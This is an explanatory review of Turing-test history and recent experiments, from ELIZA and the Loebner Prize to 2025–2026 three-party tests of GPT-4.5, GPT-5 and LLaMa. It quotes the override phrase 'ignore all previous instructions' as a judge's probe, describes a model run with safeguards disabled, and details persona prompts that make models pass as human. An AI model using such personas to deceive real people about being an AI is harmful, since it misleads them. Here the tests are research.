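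Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looks for keywords, which trigger rules for taking a sentence apart. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) sets out the steps. ELIZA swaps pronouns, so that "me" becomes "you", and finds the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence. It then tries that keyword's templates in order until one fits, and builds a reply from the pieces.

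ELIZA turns "My mother takes care of me" into "your mother takes care of you". One template fits any sentence that contains "your", then a word for a family member, then anything else. One of its replies is "Who else in your family" followed by the rest of the sentence, which here produces "Who else in your family takes care of you". The program has no other information about mothers. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that researchers got Weizenbaum's original code running again and that it reproduced his published conversation except in two places.

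The reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked to be left alone with the program, and that some psychiatrists thought it could grow into almost completely automatic therapy. This tendency to credit simple programs with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In 1972 he and his colleagues showed psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. But paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a mock model of an autistic patient who never answers, and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

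### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up a yearly contest with a prize for the most human-like program. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The organisers knew that no program could cope with free conversation, so they limited each candidate, human or machine, to a single topic. They also forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

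*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event, at which Shieber was a referee. The organisers had planned for six programs and four human foils, but rented computers failed and only two foils could take part. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, had about seven minutes with each candidate. They ranked the candidates from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

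On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was human. Across all the programs, judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 cases. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

Some of these errors may have come from the scoring. The organisers had told the judges that at least two candidates were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of these two for a computer therefore had to call a program human to follow the instructions.

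Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which, as Shieber noted, is a style and not a topic. Nonsensical replies therefore fit the program's stated topic. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then repeating questions, but the rules forbade both. Weintraub later advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test, and stopped after the prize committee threatened to sue.

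### Tricks and progress in the Loebner Prize

The contest ran until 2019 under changing rules. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the yearly winner received a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Nobody ever won the silver medal and $25,000, offered for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test, or the gold medal and $100,000, which also required the program to handle more than text.

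From 1995, judges could ask about anything, and the programs did considerably worse. Most of that year's judges were computer journalists, who knew how to expose a chatbot. The time limit also changed over the years. Judges had five minutes with each candidate in 2003. They had at least 20 minutes for each pair from 2004 to 2007, then five minutes in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. In 2008, under the five-minute limit, the winning program, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges, or 25%.

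The entrants found several ways to lower the judges' expectations. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, gave his program the persona of a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so missed prime-time television. In 1997 David Levy won with CONVERSE, which was written to express strong views on Bill Clinton. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that CONVERSE narrowly beat a program posing as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Another entrant made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

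Jason Hutchens set out to show that the contest was futile by winning it with a month's work, and his program, HeX, won in 1996. He had read transcripts of earlier contests and concluded that programs gave themselves away most clearly by repeating themselves word for word, so HeX never used the same prepared reply twice. It first looked for a prepared reply, then for signs of a trick question, to which it had witty answers. If neither worked, it tried generating a sentence by choosing each word according to which words had followed the previous two in a collection of text. This very simple form of next-word prediction produced mostly nonsense.

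Shieber argued that the Loebner contest rewarded tricks because real progress was still too far from producing a winner. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone wins with springs on his shoes, and the next year everyone builds bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers announce that flight has hardly advanced, although scientists have been learning things that will one day make it possible. Robert Epstein, who organised the first contest, had in fact concluded that there had been little progress since ELIZA.

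Loebner, in *Why a Loebner Prize*, answered that he had mainly wanted to develop the test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without trying it. That is a fair defence of holding a first contest, but the prize was a poor measure of AI software. The programs entered in 2019 still depended largely on hand-written replies. Mitsuku won for the fifth time that September, four months before Google announced its neural chatbot Meena. The contest had given no sign of the coming advance in neural chatbots because the researchers developing neural networks were not entering it.

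### Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

Rollo Carpenter's Cleverbot stored what its users typed and reused their lines in similar conversations, so people had written most of its sentences. In September 2011, at Techniche, a student festival in Guwahati, India, 30 volunteers held four-minute typed conversations, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person. An audience watched the conversations and voted along with the volunteers. Together they rated Cleverbot 59.3% human and the people 63.3%.

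This looks like a narrow miss, and it would be a pass with a 50% threshold. But the 1,334 votes covered only about 15 conversations with Cleverbot, so a few lucky conversations could have changed the result considerably. Most of the voters also could not ask Cleverbot anything.

Eugene Goostman became much more famous. Three programmers started work on it in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. In 2012 it convinced 29% of the judges that it was human at a contest marking the centenary of Turing's birth. On 7 June 2014, at a University of Reading event at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, in five-minute tests. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

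The claim depended on treating 30% as the pass mark, although Turing had only meant it as a prediction. Judges who identify the machine correctly 70% of the time can usually tell it from a person. There were also only 30 judges, so a result of 33% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%. If two of the ten judges who took the machine for a person had changed their minds, the score would have fallen below 30%.

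Kurzweil objected that Goostman's pretending to be a child with limited English effectively restricted the conversation, even though Warwick had called it unrestricted. A judge can put a strange answer about history down to the boy's age or his English. Kurzweil also published his own chat with Goostman. When he asked how many marbles were in a bowl, it said it had forgotten the number. It kept complaining, in the same words, that he had not said where he lived, even after he had told it more than once.

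He had predicted something like this in his 2005 book, where he wrote that people would start announcing passes too early and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk the claims. He thought machines would be able to pass long before most people agreed that one had. This is plausible, given how many versions of the test there are, but it means that neither a disputed claim nor a lack of agreement counts against his forecast. He and Kapor avoided much of this problem in their 2029 wager by agreeing on rules in advance.

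### "Human or Not?"

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs tested language models on a far larger scale with an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a chatbot and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five.

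The chatbots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Each had a persona prompt with a name, a job and a personality, and some prompts also included local news and weather. The designers added typing delays and had some of the chatbots leave the chat if a player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall. They recognised 73% of people and 60% of chatbots, so they took a chatbot for human 40% of the time. Jannai and colleagues called 60% not much better than chance and compared the overall 68% with Turing's 70%. That comparison is loose, because the 68% includes games in which the partner was a person. Comparing the 73% of people and the 40% of chatbots that players judged human is more useful. The gap of 33 percentage points shows that players could tell the two apart to some extent.

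Many players took rudeness and spelling mistakes as signs of a human, but the designers had given their chatbots both traits. Players recognised vulgar chatbots only 52% of the time. Questions about personal relationships worked no better than average. This is weak evidence against Kapor's expectation that questions about human experience would expose a machine, although two minutes leaves little time to follow up on an answer.

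Jones and Bergen (2023) pointed out in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the players were both judges and candidates, and had to spend part of their two minutes proving that they were human. Some players pretended to be chatbots instead, and "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases that people typed.

### The two-party studies of GPT-4

In a 2023 study, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, assigned separate roles to questioners and respondents and limited each conversation to five minutes. Volunteers who found the test online questioned either a person or one of many versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, each with different instructions. Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games.

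GPT-4's results depended heavily on the persona prompt. Judges took it for human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, although the worst was used in only 18 games. The best prompt described a sassy young person who types in lower case, makes spelling mistakes, is bad at maths and doesn't know much. Judges took real people for human in 66% of games. The figure for ELIZA was 22%, slightly higher than for GPT-3.5 with any prompt, partly because ELIZA was not wordy or helpful like a language model. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

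The researchers had tried many prompts and reported the best, so they ran a more careful test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) registered their predictions in advance, paid 500 participants, and gave each judge only one game. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because GPT-4's score, unlike ELIZA's, was not significantly below 50%. But 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test, because the score also depends on how trusting the judges are. To pass, a machine should be called human as often as people are. GPT-4 failed by that standard because it scored 13 points lower than people did, a statistically significant gap, so the paper's title overstates the result.

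*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports a later experiment with students in which judges took the newer GPT-4o for human 77% of the time and real people 71%. GPT-4o played only 63 of these games, so its lead could easily be due to chance, but it no longer trailed real people.

Temtsin and colleagues compare the persona in these studies to Goostman, since a young person who admits to knowing little also encourages judges to excuse mistakes. The 2024 results partly support this comparison. GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4 with the same instructions, although Jones and Bergen had predicted a clear difference. But the persona can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 fooled judges in only 14% of 28 games in 2023 with a very similar prompt.

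The judges also asked fairly easy questions. In 2024, 36% of them made small talk, and they cited style far more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their verdicts. Judges who asked about logic and maths were right 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. This gives some support to Kapor's view, but judges chose their own questions, so better judges may have been more likely to pick these topics.

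Being able to ask questions seems to have helped judges surprisingly little. For *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had other students read transcripts from the student experiment. The readers were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the judges who held the conversations, and the difference was not significant. Readers judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it used the persona prompt, but only 30% when its instructions just told it to convince the judge. So a good persona could fool readers as well as judges, and most judges were not using their freedom to ask searching questions.

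### Why a two-party test is easier for the machine

Jones and Bergen (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a three-party test is probably harder for the machine, partly because the judge can compare its answers directly with a person's. In a two-party test the judge can only compare them with a general idea of how people chat, which is vague enough to allow for uninterested replies and bad spelling.

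The other reason is that judges in a two-party test don't know how common machines are. In the 2024 study, only about a quarter of the judges faced a person, but the instructions told them just that they would meet a human or an AI. Overall, they gave this share of "human" verdicts:

(54% + 50% + 22% + 67%) ÷ 4 ≈ 48%

This is almost twice the true share of people. Judges would probably have been more suspicious if they had known that three candidates in four were machines. Judges can also overestimate the share of machines. In 2023 few people were often online, and judges who met one machine after another began to expect machines. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games for this reason. In a three-party test, by contrast, the judge knows that exactly one candidate is human.

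A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the format matters. Suppose that a judge in a three-party test forms a separate verdict on each candidate, as in a two-party test. If the judge thinks one is human and the other a machine, the choice is easy, and if both seem human or both seem like machines, the judge tosses a coin. For GPT-4 in 2024, this gives:

win rate = 50% − (67% − 54%) ÷ 2 = 43.5%

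The table applies the same calculation to the other tests.

| Test | Machine judged human | People judged human | Estimated three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", all chatbots, 2023 | 40% | 73% | 34% |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt, 2023 | 50% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, student judges | 77% | 71% | 53% |

The first three estimates probably overstate the machines' performance, because a real judge who was unsure about both candidates could still pick the one that seemed slightly more human.

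A two-party test has the advantage that the result of each game doesn't depend on how human a foil seems, which Jones and Bergen gave as a reason for using it in 2024. In a three-party test, a machine can win because the human foil is dull, evasive or joking, so researchers also have to find foils who will make a serious effort.

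## Tests against a human rival, 2025–2026

Several groups ran three-party tests of large language models in 2025 and 2026, with very different results. Judges in San Diego picked GPT-4.5 over the human rival in 73% of games, while judges in New Zealand picked GPT-4-Turbo in one game out of 37.

### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the 73% figure in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which PNAS published in May 2026. They had released the main results as a preprint in March 2025.

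Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, whose average age was 21, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, whose average age was 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human foil. The judge chatted with both candidates on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human, how confident they were and why. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies to imitate typing. They analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge sent each candidate about four.

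The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA. A basic prompt told the language models they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also contained some recent news and the instructions that human players received. A longer persona prompt told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. They measured the final scores in new games, so this choice didn't inflate them.

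| Win rate | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against, and LLaMa about matched them. GPT-4.5 won half as often with the basic prompt and was not significantly better than a 1960s chatbot. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

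Jones and Bergen don't think that needing a persona prompt undermines the pass, because every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Their argument seems right if the question is whether any machine can pass. But the system that passed was a model combined with a prompt that people wrote.

### What "indistinguishable" means

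Judges who guess will rarely pick the machine exactly half the time. Researchers therefore ask whether the win rate is too far from 50% for guessing to be a likely explanation. The usual yardstick is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with student judges, or 45.4%:

standard error = 50 ÷ √108 = 4.8 percentage points

distance from chance = (45.4 − 50) ÷ 4.8 = −0.96 standard errors

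Guessing often produces a deviation this large, so LLaMa's score is not significantly below 50%, and Jones and Bergen count it as a pass. ELIZA won 11 of 60 games with the same group, which is more than four standard errors below 50%, a result that guessing would almost never produce.

LLaMa's result is weak evidence on its own, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Its true win rate with such students could plausibly be from 36% to 55%. Small experiments are also easier to pass, because winning 3 of 10 games is not significantly below 50%, while winning 30 of 100 is.

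Inattentive judges could also make a poor machine look good. If every judge clicked at random, every machine would win about half its games and pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them were paying attention and could detect a bad imitation, though this doesn't show that they could detect a fairly good one.

GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on this control. It won 185 of 254 games, and its win rate was significantly above half in both groups, which random clicking can't explain. The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that LLaMa did.

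### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games, because five minutes is a short time to question two candidates. They recruited 205 people through Prolific and analysed 396 games. A typical conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5 was only marginally above chance.

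Temtsin and colleagues point out that the margin was narrower than in the five-minute games and ask whether still longer games would change the outcome. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% with online participants to GPT-5's 59% may be due to the change of model rather than the extra time. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison, because Jones and Bergen tested both at each time limit with people from the same website. LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either fall could be due to chance, but together they suggest that extra time helps judges a little. Within the 15-minute games, however, judges who exchanged more messages did no better than the rest.

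### The New Zealand experiment

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and ran Turing's man–woman game as well. They recruited students and staff at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch and analysed 37 games of each kind. Each of the 185 participants played only once. The researchers kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the computer games to avoid including experts.

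After practising on a dummy chatbot, the judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each candidate. To give a verdict, the judge stuck a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one marked "HUMAN" on the other. Judges took an average of 14 minutes in the computer games and 24 minutes in the man–woman games.

GPT-4-Turbo fooled the judges in 1 of 37 games (3%), while the men fooled them in 21 of 37 man–woman games (57%). The computer therefore fell far short of Turing's standard, which required it to mislead judges about as often as the men did.

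The judges' performance in the man–woman games was not significantly different from guessing, so for these players Turing's standard is close to the usual 50% mark. But there were only 37 games, so the men's true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

The philosopher Restrepo Echavarría had found something similar with ChatGPT-4. In ten seven-minute games, which he described in 2025, judges identified the machine nine times. If they had been guessing, the probability of exactly nine correct verdicts would have been:

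10 ÷ 2^10 = 0.98%

This figure is the probability of the result if ChatGPT-4 and the human foils were indistinguishable, not the probability that ChatGPT-4 passes the test, as Temtsin and colleagues present it. So the judges probably could tell them apart, but ten games are too few to show how well. ChatGPT-4's true win rate could have been as high as about 45%.

In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that the model fails and his claim that nobody had run a serious test before. Temtsin and colleagues complain that he didn't say whether the judges talked to both candidates at once, or why he chose seven minutes.

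### Why the results conflict

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have passed elsewhere because time limits were short. Their data give this little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and judges were right in all of the few computer games that lasted five minutes or less. But judges were wrong in only one computer game, so the data could hardly have shown a link. The 15-minute replication is stronger evidence against this explanation, because GPT-5 won most of its games even though judges had about as long as the average judge in Christchurch took.

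The models differed more than the time limits did. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, while GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out in 2025. But model age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 had an estimated three-party win rate of 44% in the 2024 study, using a persona prompt with instructions to be casual and a little cheeky.

The prompt in Christchurch was quite different. GPT-4-Turbo had to pose as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", which few students do in chat. It was also supposed to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the chat program added a delay, very fast replies may have revealed that it was a machine.

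Temtsin and colleagues chose their model by asking candidates whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, then holding a ten-question conversation. Jones and Bergen prepared their imitator more carefully, comparing several prompts and keeping the best. This preparation matters because one good imitator is enough to show that machines can pass, while a failure is evidence only about the model and prompt tested.

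The setting probably contributed too. Jones and Bergen couldn't see what their online participants were doing, and Temtsin and colleagues note that something like a phone call could spoil a game. But distraction should make verdicts more random and push the win rate towards 50%. Distraction can't easily explain why judges preferred GPT-4.5 to real people or why they still recognised ELIZA.

Differences between the judges look less important. Both experiments used university students, and both excluded or did not seek experts. The students in San Diego, like the judges in Christchurch, could ask each other about their own campus, though GPT-4.5's prompt included the current psychology class schedule. They did somewhat better than the online participants, but still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, 69% of the time.

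A live experiment with two different models also suggests that the model and its instructions affect the result. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) includes the experiment, and the manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the details. Judges used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. They identified the machine every time. It sometimes refused a question by saying that it was an AI program, and its replies differed from the humans' in length and timing.

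The researchers then switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. In 188 new games with 28 judges and up to eight exchanges, the judges started making mistakes, though they did better as the conversations got longer. Either the model's abilities or the missing safeguards could explain the change. Either way, GPT-3.5's failure doesn't carry over to a different model.

The results therefore most likely conflict because GPT-4-Turbo was both older and badly disguised. Temtsin and colleagues call it premature to say that any language model has passed, and think their result may extend to other models. The later results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make this hard to accept for five- and 15-minute tests. Running the Christchurch procedure with a newer model and a better persona would settle much of the disagreement.

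### A test in Finnish

All these tests were in English, which supplies far more training text than most languages. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore expected a language model to do worse in Finland. Finnish is a small language, and its everyday spoken form differs a lot from the formal Finnish of most published text. They preregistered their prediction that judges would tell the model from the human more often than chance.

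The game took place online in May 2026, and 36 people completed it. Each participant acted as a judge while also answering another judge's questions. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and judged which was which. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge chose the lowest of four confidence levels.

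Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored this as:

(17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03

A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, so ChatGPT passed and the prediction failed. Excluding undecided verdicts, the win rate is 48%, but with so few games the true figure could easily be 35% or 60%.

Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Their length overstates how much tougher this test was than the ones in San Diego, because participants spent part of the time answering other people's questions. The median judge asked only five questions, which left little room for the follow-ups a suspicious judge needs to ask.

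The model wrote the persona prompt itself, which was the most original part of the experiment. Segersven and Henttonen described the test to the model and asked for a prompt that would make a language model answer credibly. It suggested an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes answers evasively and avoids lists and "textbook-like structure". So at least one newer model could work out what it takes to seem human, though the researchers had to ask it to. Bergen had doubted that the models in San Diego could work this out.

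They also helped ChatGPT by telling it how long the human foil's answer was, so that it could write one of similar length. This removed a clue that had little to do with understanding Finnish culture, but that judges in an ordinary test could use. Nobody knows how much difference it made.

### Questions and cues that helped judges

Most judges in San Diego didn't ask difficult questions. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether a candidate was human in 19% of games. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like Turing's examples from arithmetic and chess.

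The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, like "ignore all previous instructions". This will probably puzzle a person, whereas a language model may obey it or react too smoothly. But few judges tried these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Students asked more logic and maths questions than the online participants did, but they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so the questions they chose don't fully explain their advantage.

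When they explained their verdicts, judges mentioned style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many just had a feeling. The most reliable reasons were how directly a candidate dealt with questions and gaps in its knowledge. Judges were often right when they picked a candidate as human because it didn't know something any AI should know.

In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen measured which cues helped judges reach the right verdict. They grouped the judges' 178 verdicts on individual answers by the main reason for each, and scored each group from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right).

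| Main reason for the verdict | Share of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 33% | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and habits of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Contact with the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. In 23 verdicts they judged an answer human because it used spoken Finnish, and they were right only twice. One judge asked what advice the candidates would give to their ten-year-old selves. The machine said, in casual Finnish, not to worry so much about what other people think. The person recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the machine for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

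These categories are partly a matter of judgment, and the two researchers at first disagreed about 39% of the verdicts. The result for spoken Finnish doesn't depend much on this, because the judges mentioned spoken Finnish themselves. That result also explains why a persona prompt is so effective, since many people still expect AI to write formally and take a machine that writes casually for a person.

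### Kapor's objection about experience

The San Diego results count against Kapor's view that questions about human experience would expose a machine. Such questions, like those about the weather, were among the least effective that judges asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models were trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they could easily imitate people who had felt these things.

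In Finland, too, verdicts based on the senses or physical surroundings were right no more than half the time, although there were only 14 of them. Verdicts based on memories, tastes and feelings were right slightly more often than chance would predict. People evidently put more of their tacit knowledge into writing than Kapor assumed, or at least enough for a model to answer a few questions.

The best evidence on Kapor's side comes from a 2025 test that Segersven and a colleague ran among rock climbers. The language model got the facts and slang of climbing right, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Perhaps climbers write less about these things than people in general write about love, or describe them in ways that mean little to anyone who hasn't climbed.

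A judge can exploit such a gap only if the human foil is a climber too. Otherwise both candidates will answer poorly, and the machine may even give the better answer. Kapor was also thinking of a smart judge determined to expose the machine, not one who asks four questions and then guesses. His claim that text can't supply tacit knowledge looks wrong for common experiences, but a careful judge who shares a specialised experience may still have an advantage.

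### Could better judges tell the difference?

Judges may fail to identify the machine because its text is just like a person's, or because they overlook real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people then saw a human answer next to one from GPT-4 or GPT-5 and had to say which was which.

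A simple statistical model that used only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People did much worse. On a scale where 0 means guessing, their ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as the judge.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same in conversations. In most of their 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges only read or looked at something and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The tests also covered photo captions, word associations and several visual tasks. Judges who read finished conversations correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. A simple classifier given only one sentence at a time correctly identified people 65% of the time and machines 67%. But the researchers had trained it on examples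 from the same machines, and it did slightly worse than human judges on machines that were not in its training data.

Machines are not always better judges than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversations, which people judged correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Spoken tests fall outside Turing's rules, however.

Expertise seems to help a little. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machines but not at recognising humans. Telling ordinary judges whether each practice verdict was right made no significant difference. In San Diego, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying the AI's answer in GPT-5 pairs, but not the human's.

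The evidence on longer conversations is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that extending finished conversations from 24 messages to 48 made the best language models somewhat less convincing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers choosing between real and AI-generated group discussions picked the real one 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect. Readers can't ask follow-up questions, so these results provide little evidence of what a good judge could do with more time.

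Judges who know the person being imitated can look for that person's own style, which is more specific than a general human style. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate one of the authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. The judges were the author's friends and colleagues, who had up to ten minutes and were limited to a set topic. They picked the real author over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. When the machine competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, they picked the machine in 7 of 10 rounds.

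Neither result differs significantly from guessing, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. Their rules also disqualified players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what someone had given the judge for a birthday. Such questions would have made the game much easier for the judges.

Jones and Bergen suggest improving future tests by recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts, letting them practise, and extending conversations to an hour or more.

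### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Turing thought that if people couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would have no good reason to call only the person intelligent. Critics have long replied that people are too ready to see intelligence in simple programs. The results partly support them, since ELIZA won about as often as GPT-4o with the basic prompt. But many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so less because it seemed intelligent than because it didn't seem like a helpful assistant. They said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

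Intelligence can even be a disadvantage. The judges in Restrepo Echavarría's games said they had recognised ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the person. In San Diego, not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models had won by making mistakes as a person would, which he didn't think was the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

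Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. In 1950, machines differed from people most obviously in that they couldn't reason or talk about many subjects. Computers have since become so good at logic and arithmetic that judges look for differences elsewhere, mainly in social behaviour.

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that the models didn't pass through superficial tricks alone. In a three-party test, the machine has to seem more human than a real person in half the games, and the paper argues that superficial tricks can't explain such a success, even though a superficial fault can explain a failure. This argument is weakened by the fact that a judge who decides by style can prefer slang in a direct comparison too. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at reasoning.

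Still, GPT-4.5 needed more than slang to pass, because it had to give sensible answers to whatever hundreds of judges typed. ELIZA lost because it couldn't do this. The passes therefore show a broad ability to converse. But most judges tested only a small part of human intelligence, so the passes don't show how much of it the programs have.

Segersven and Henttonen prefer to call the test a measure of cultural competence, meaning how well someone can pass as a member of a particular community. Sociologists have used the same game for two decades to study people. In earlier Finnish research, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, found majority Finns hard to imitate. Language usually gave human impostors away, but ChatGPT's language misled the judges. On this view, critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how hard it is to talk like a local.

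Others doubt that imitation is the right thing to measure. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* that fluent language, like skill at chess, is "not conclusive proof of general intelligence", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*. An August 2026 article in the same journal called for people to rethink how they evaluate AI. It said that the old focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

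Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so in a sense they could tell it from a person, since somebody who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, then, the machine was distinguishable from a human. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can be better at seeming human than most people, just as it can be better at writing poems. They add that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The objection matters little for Turing's purposes, since he asked only how often the judge would decide wrongly.

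Rapaport argues that there are many Turing-like tests rather than a single Turing test, and that it is better to ask whether a system has consistently passed many of them with many judges. Language models have begun to do this in short conversations with ordinary people. Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing by judges who know what to look for. The test that GPT-4.5 passed was much closer to friendly conversation, with small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and jailbreaks in very few.

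## The prospects of a pass under the wager's rules by 2029

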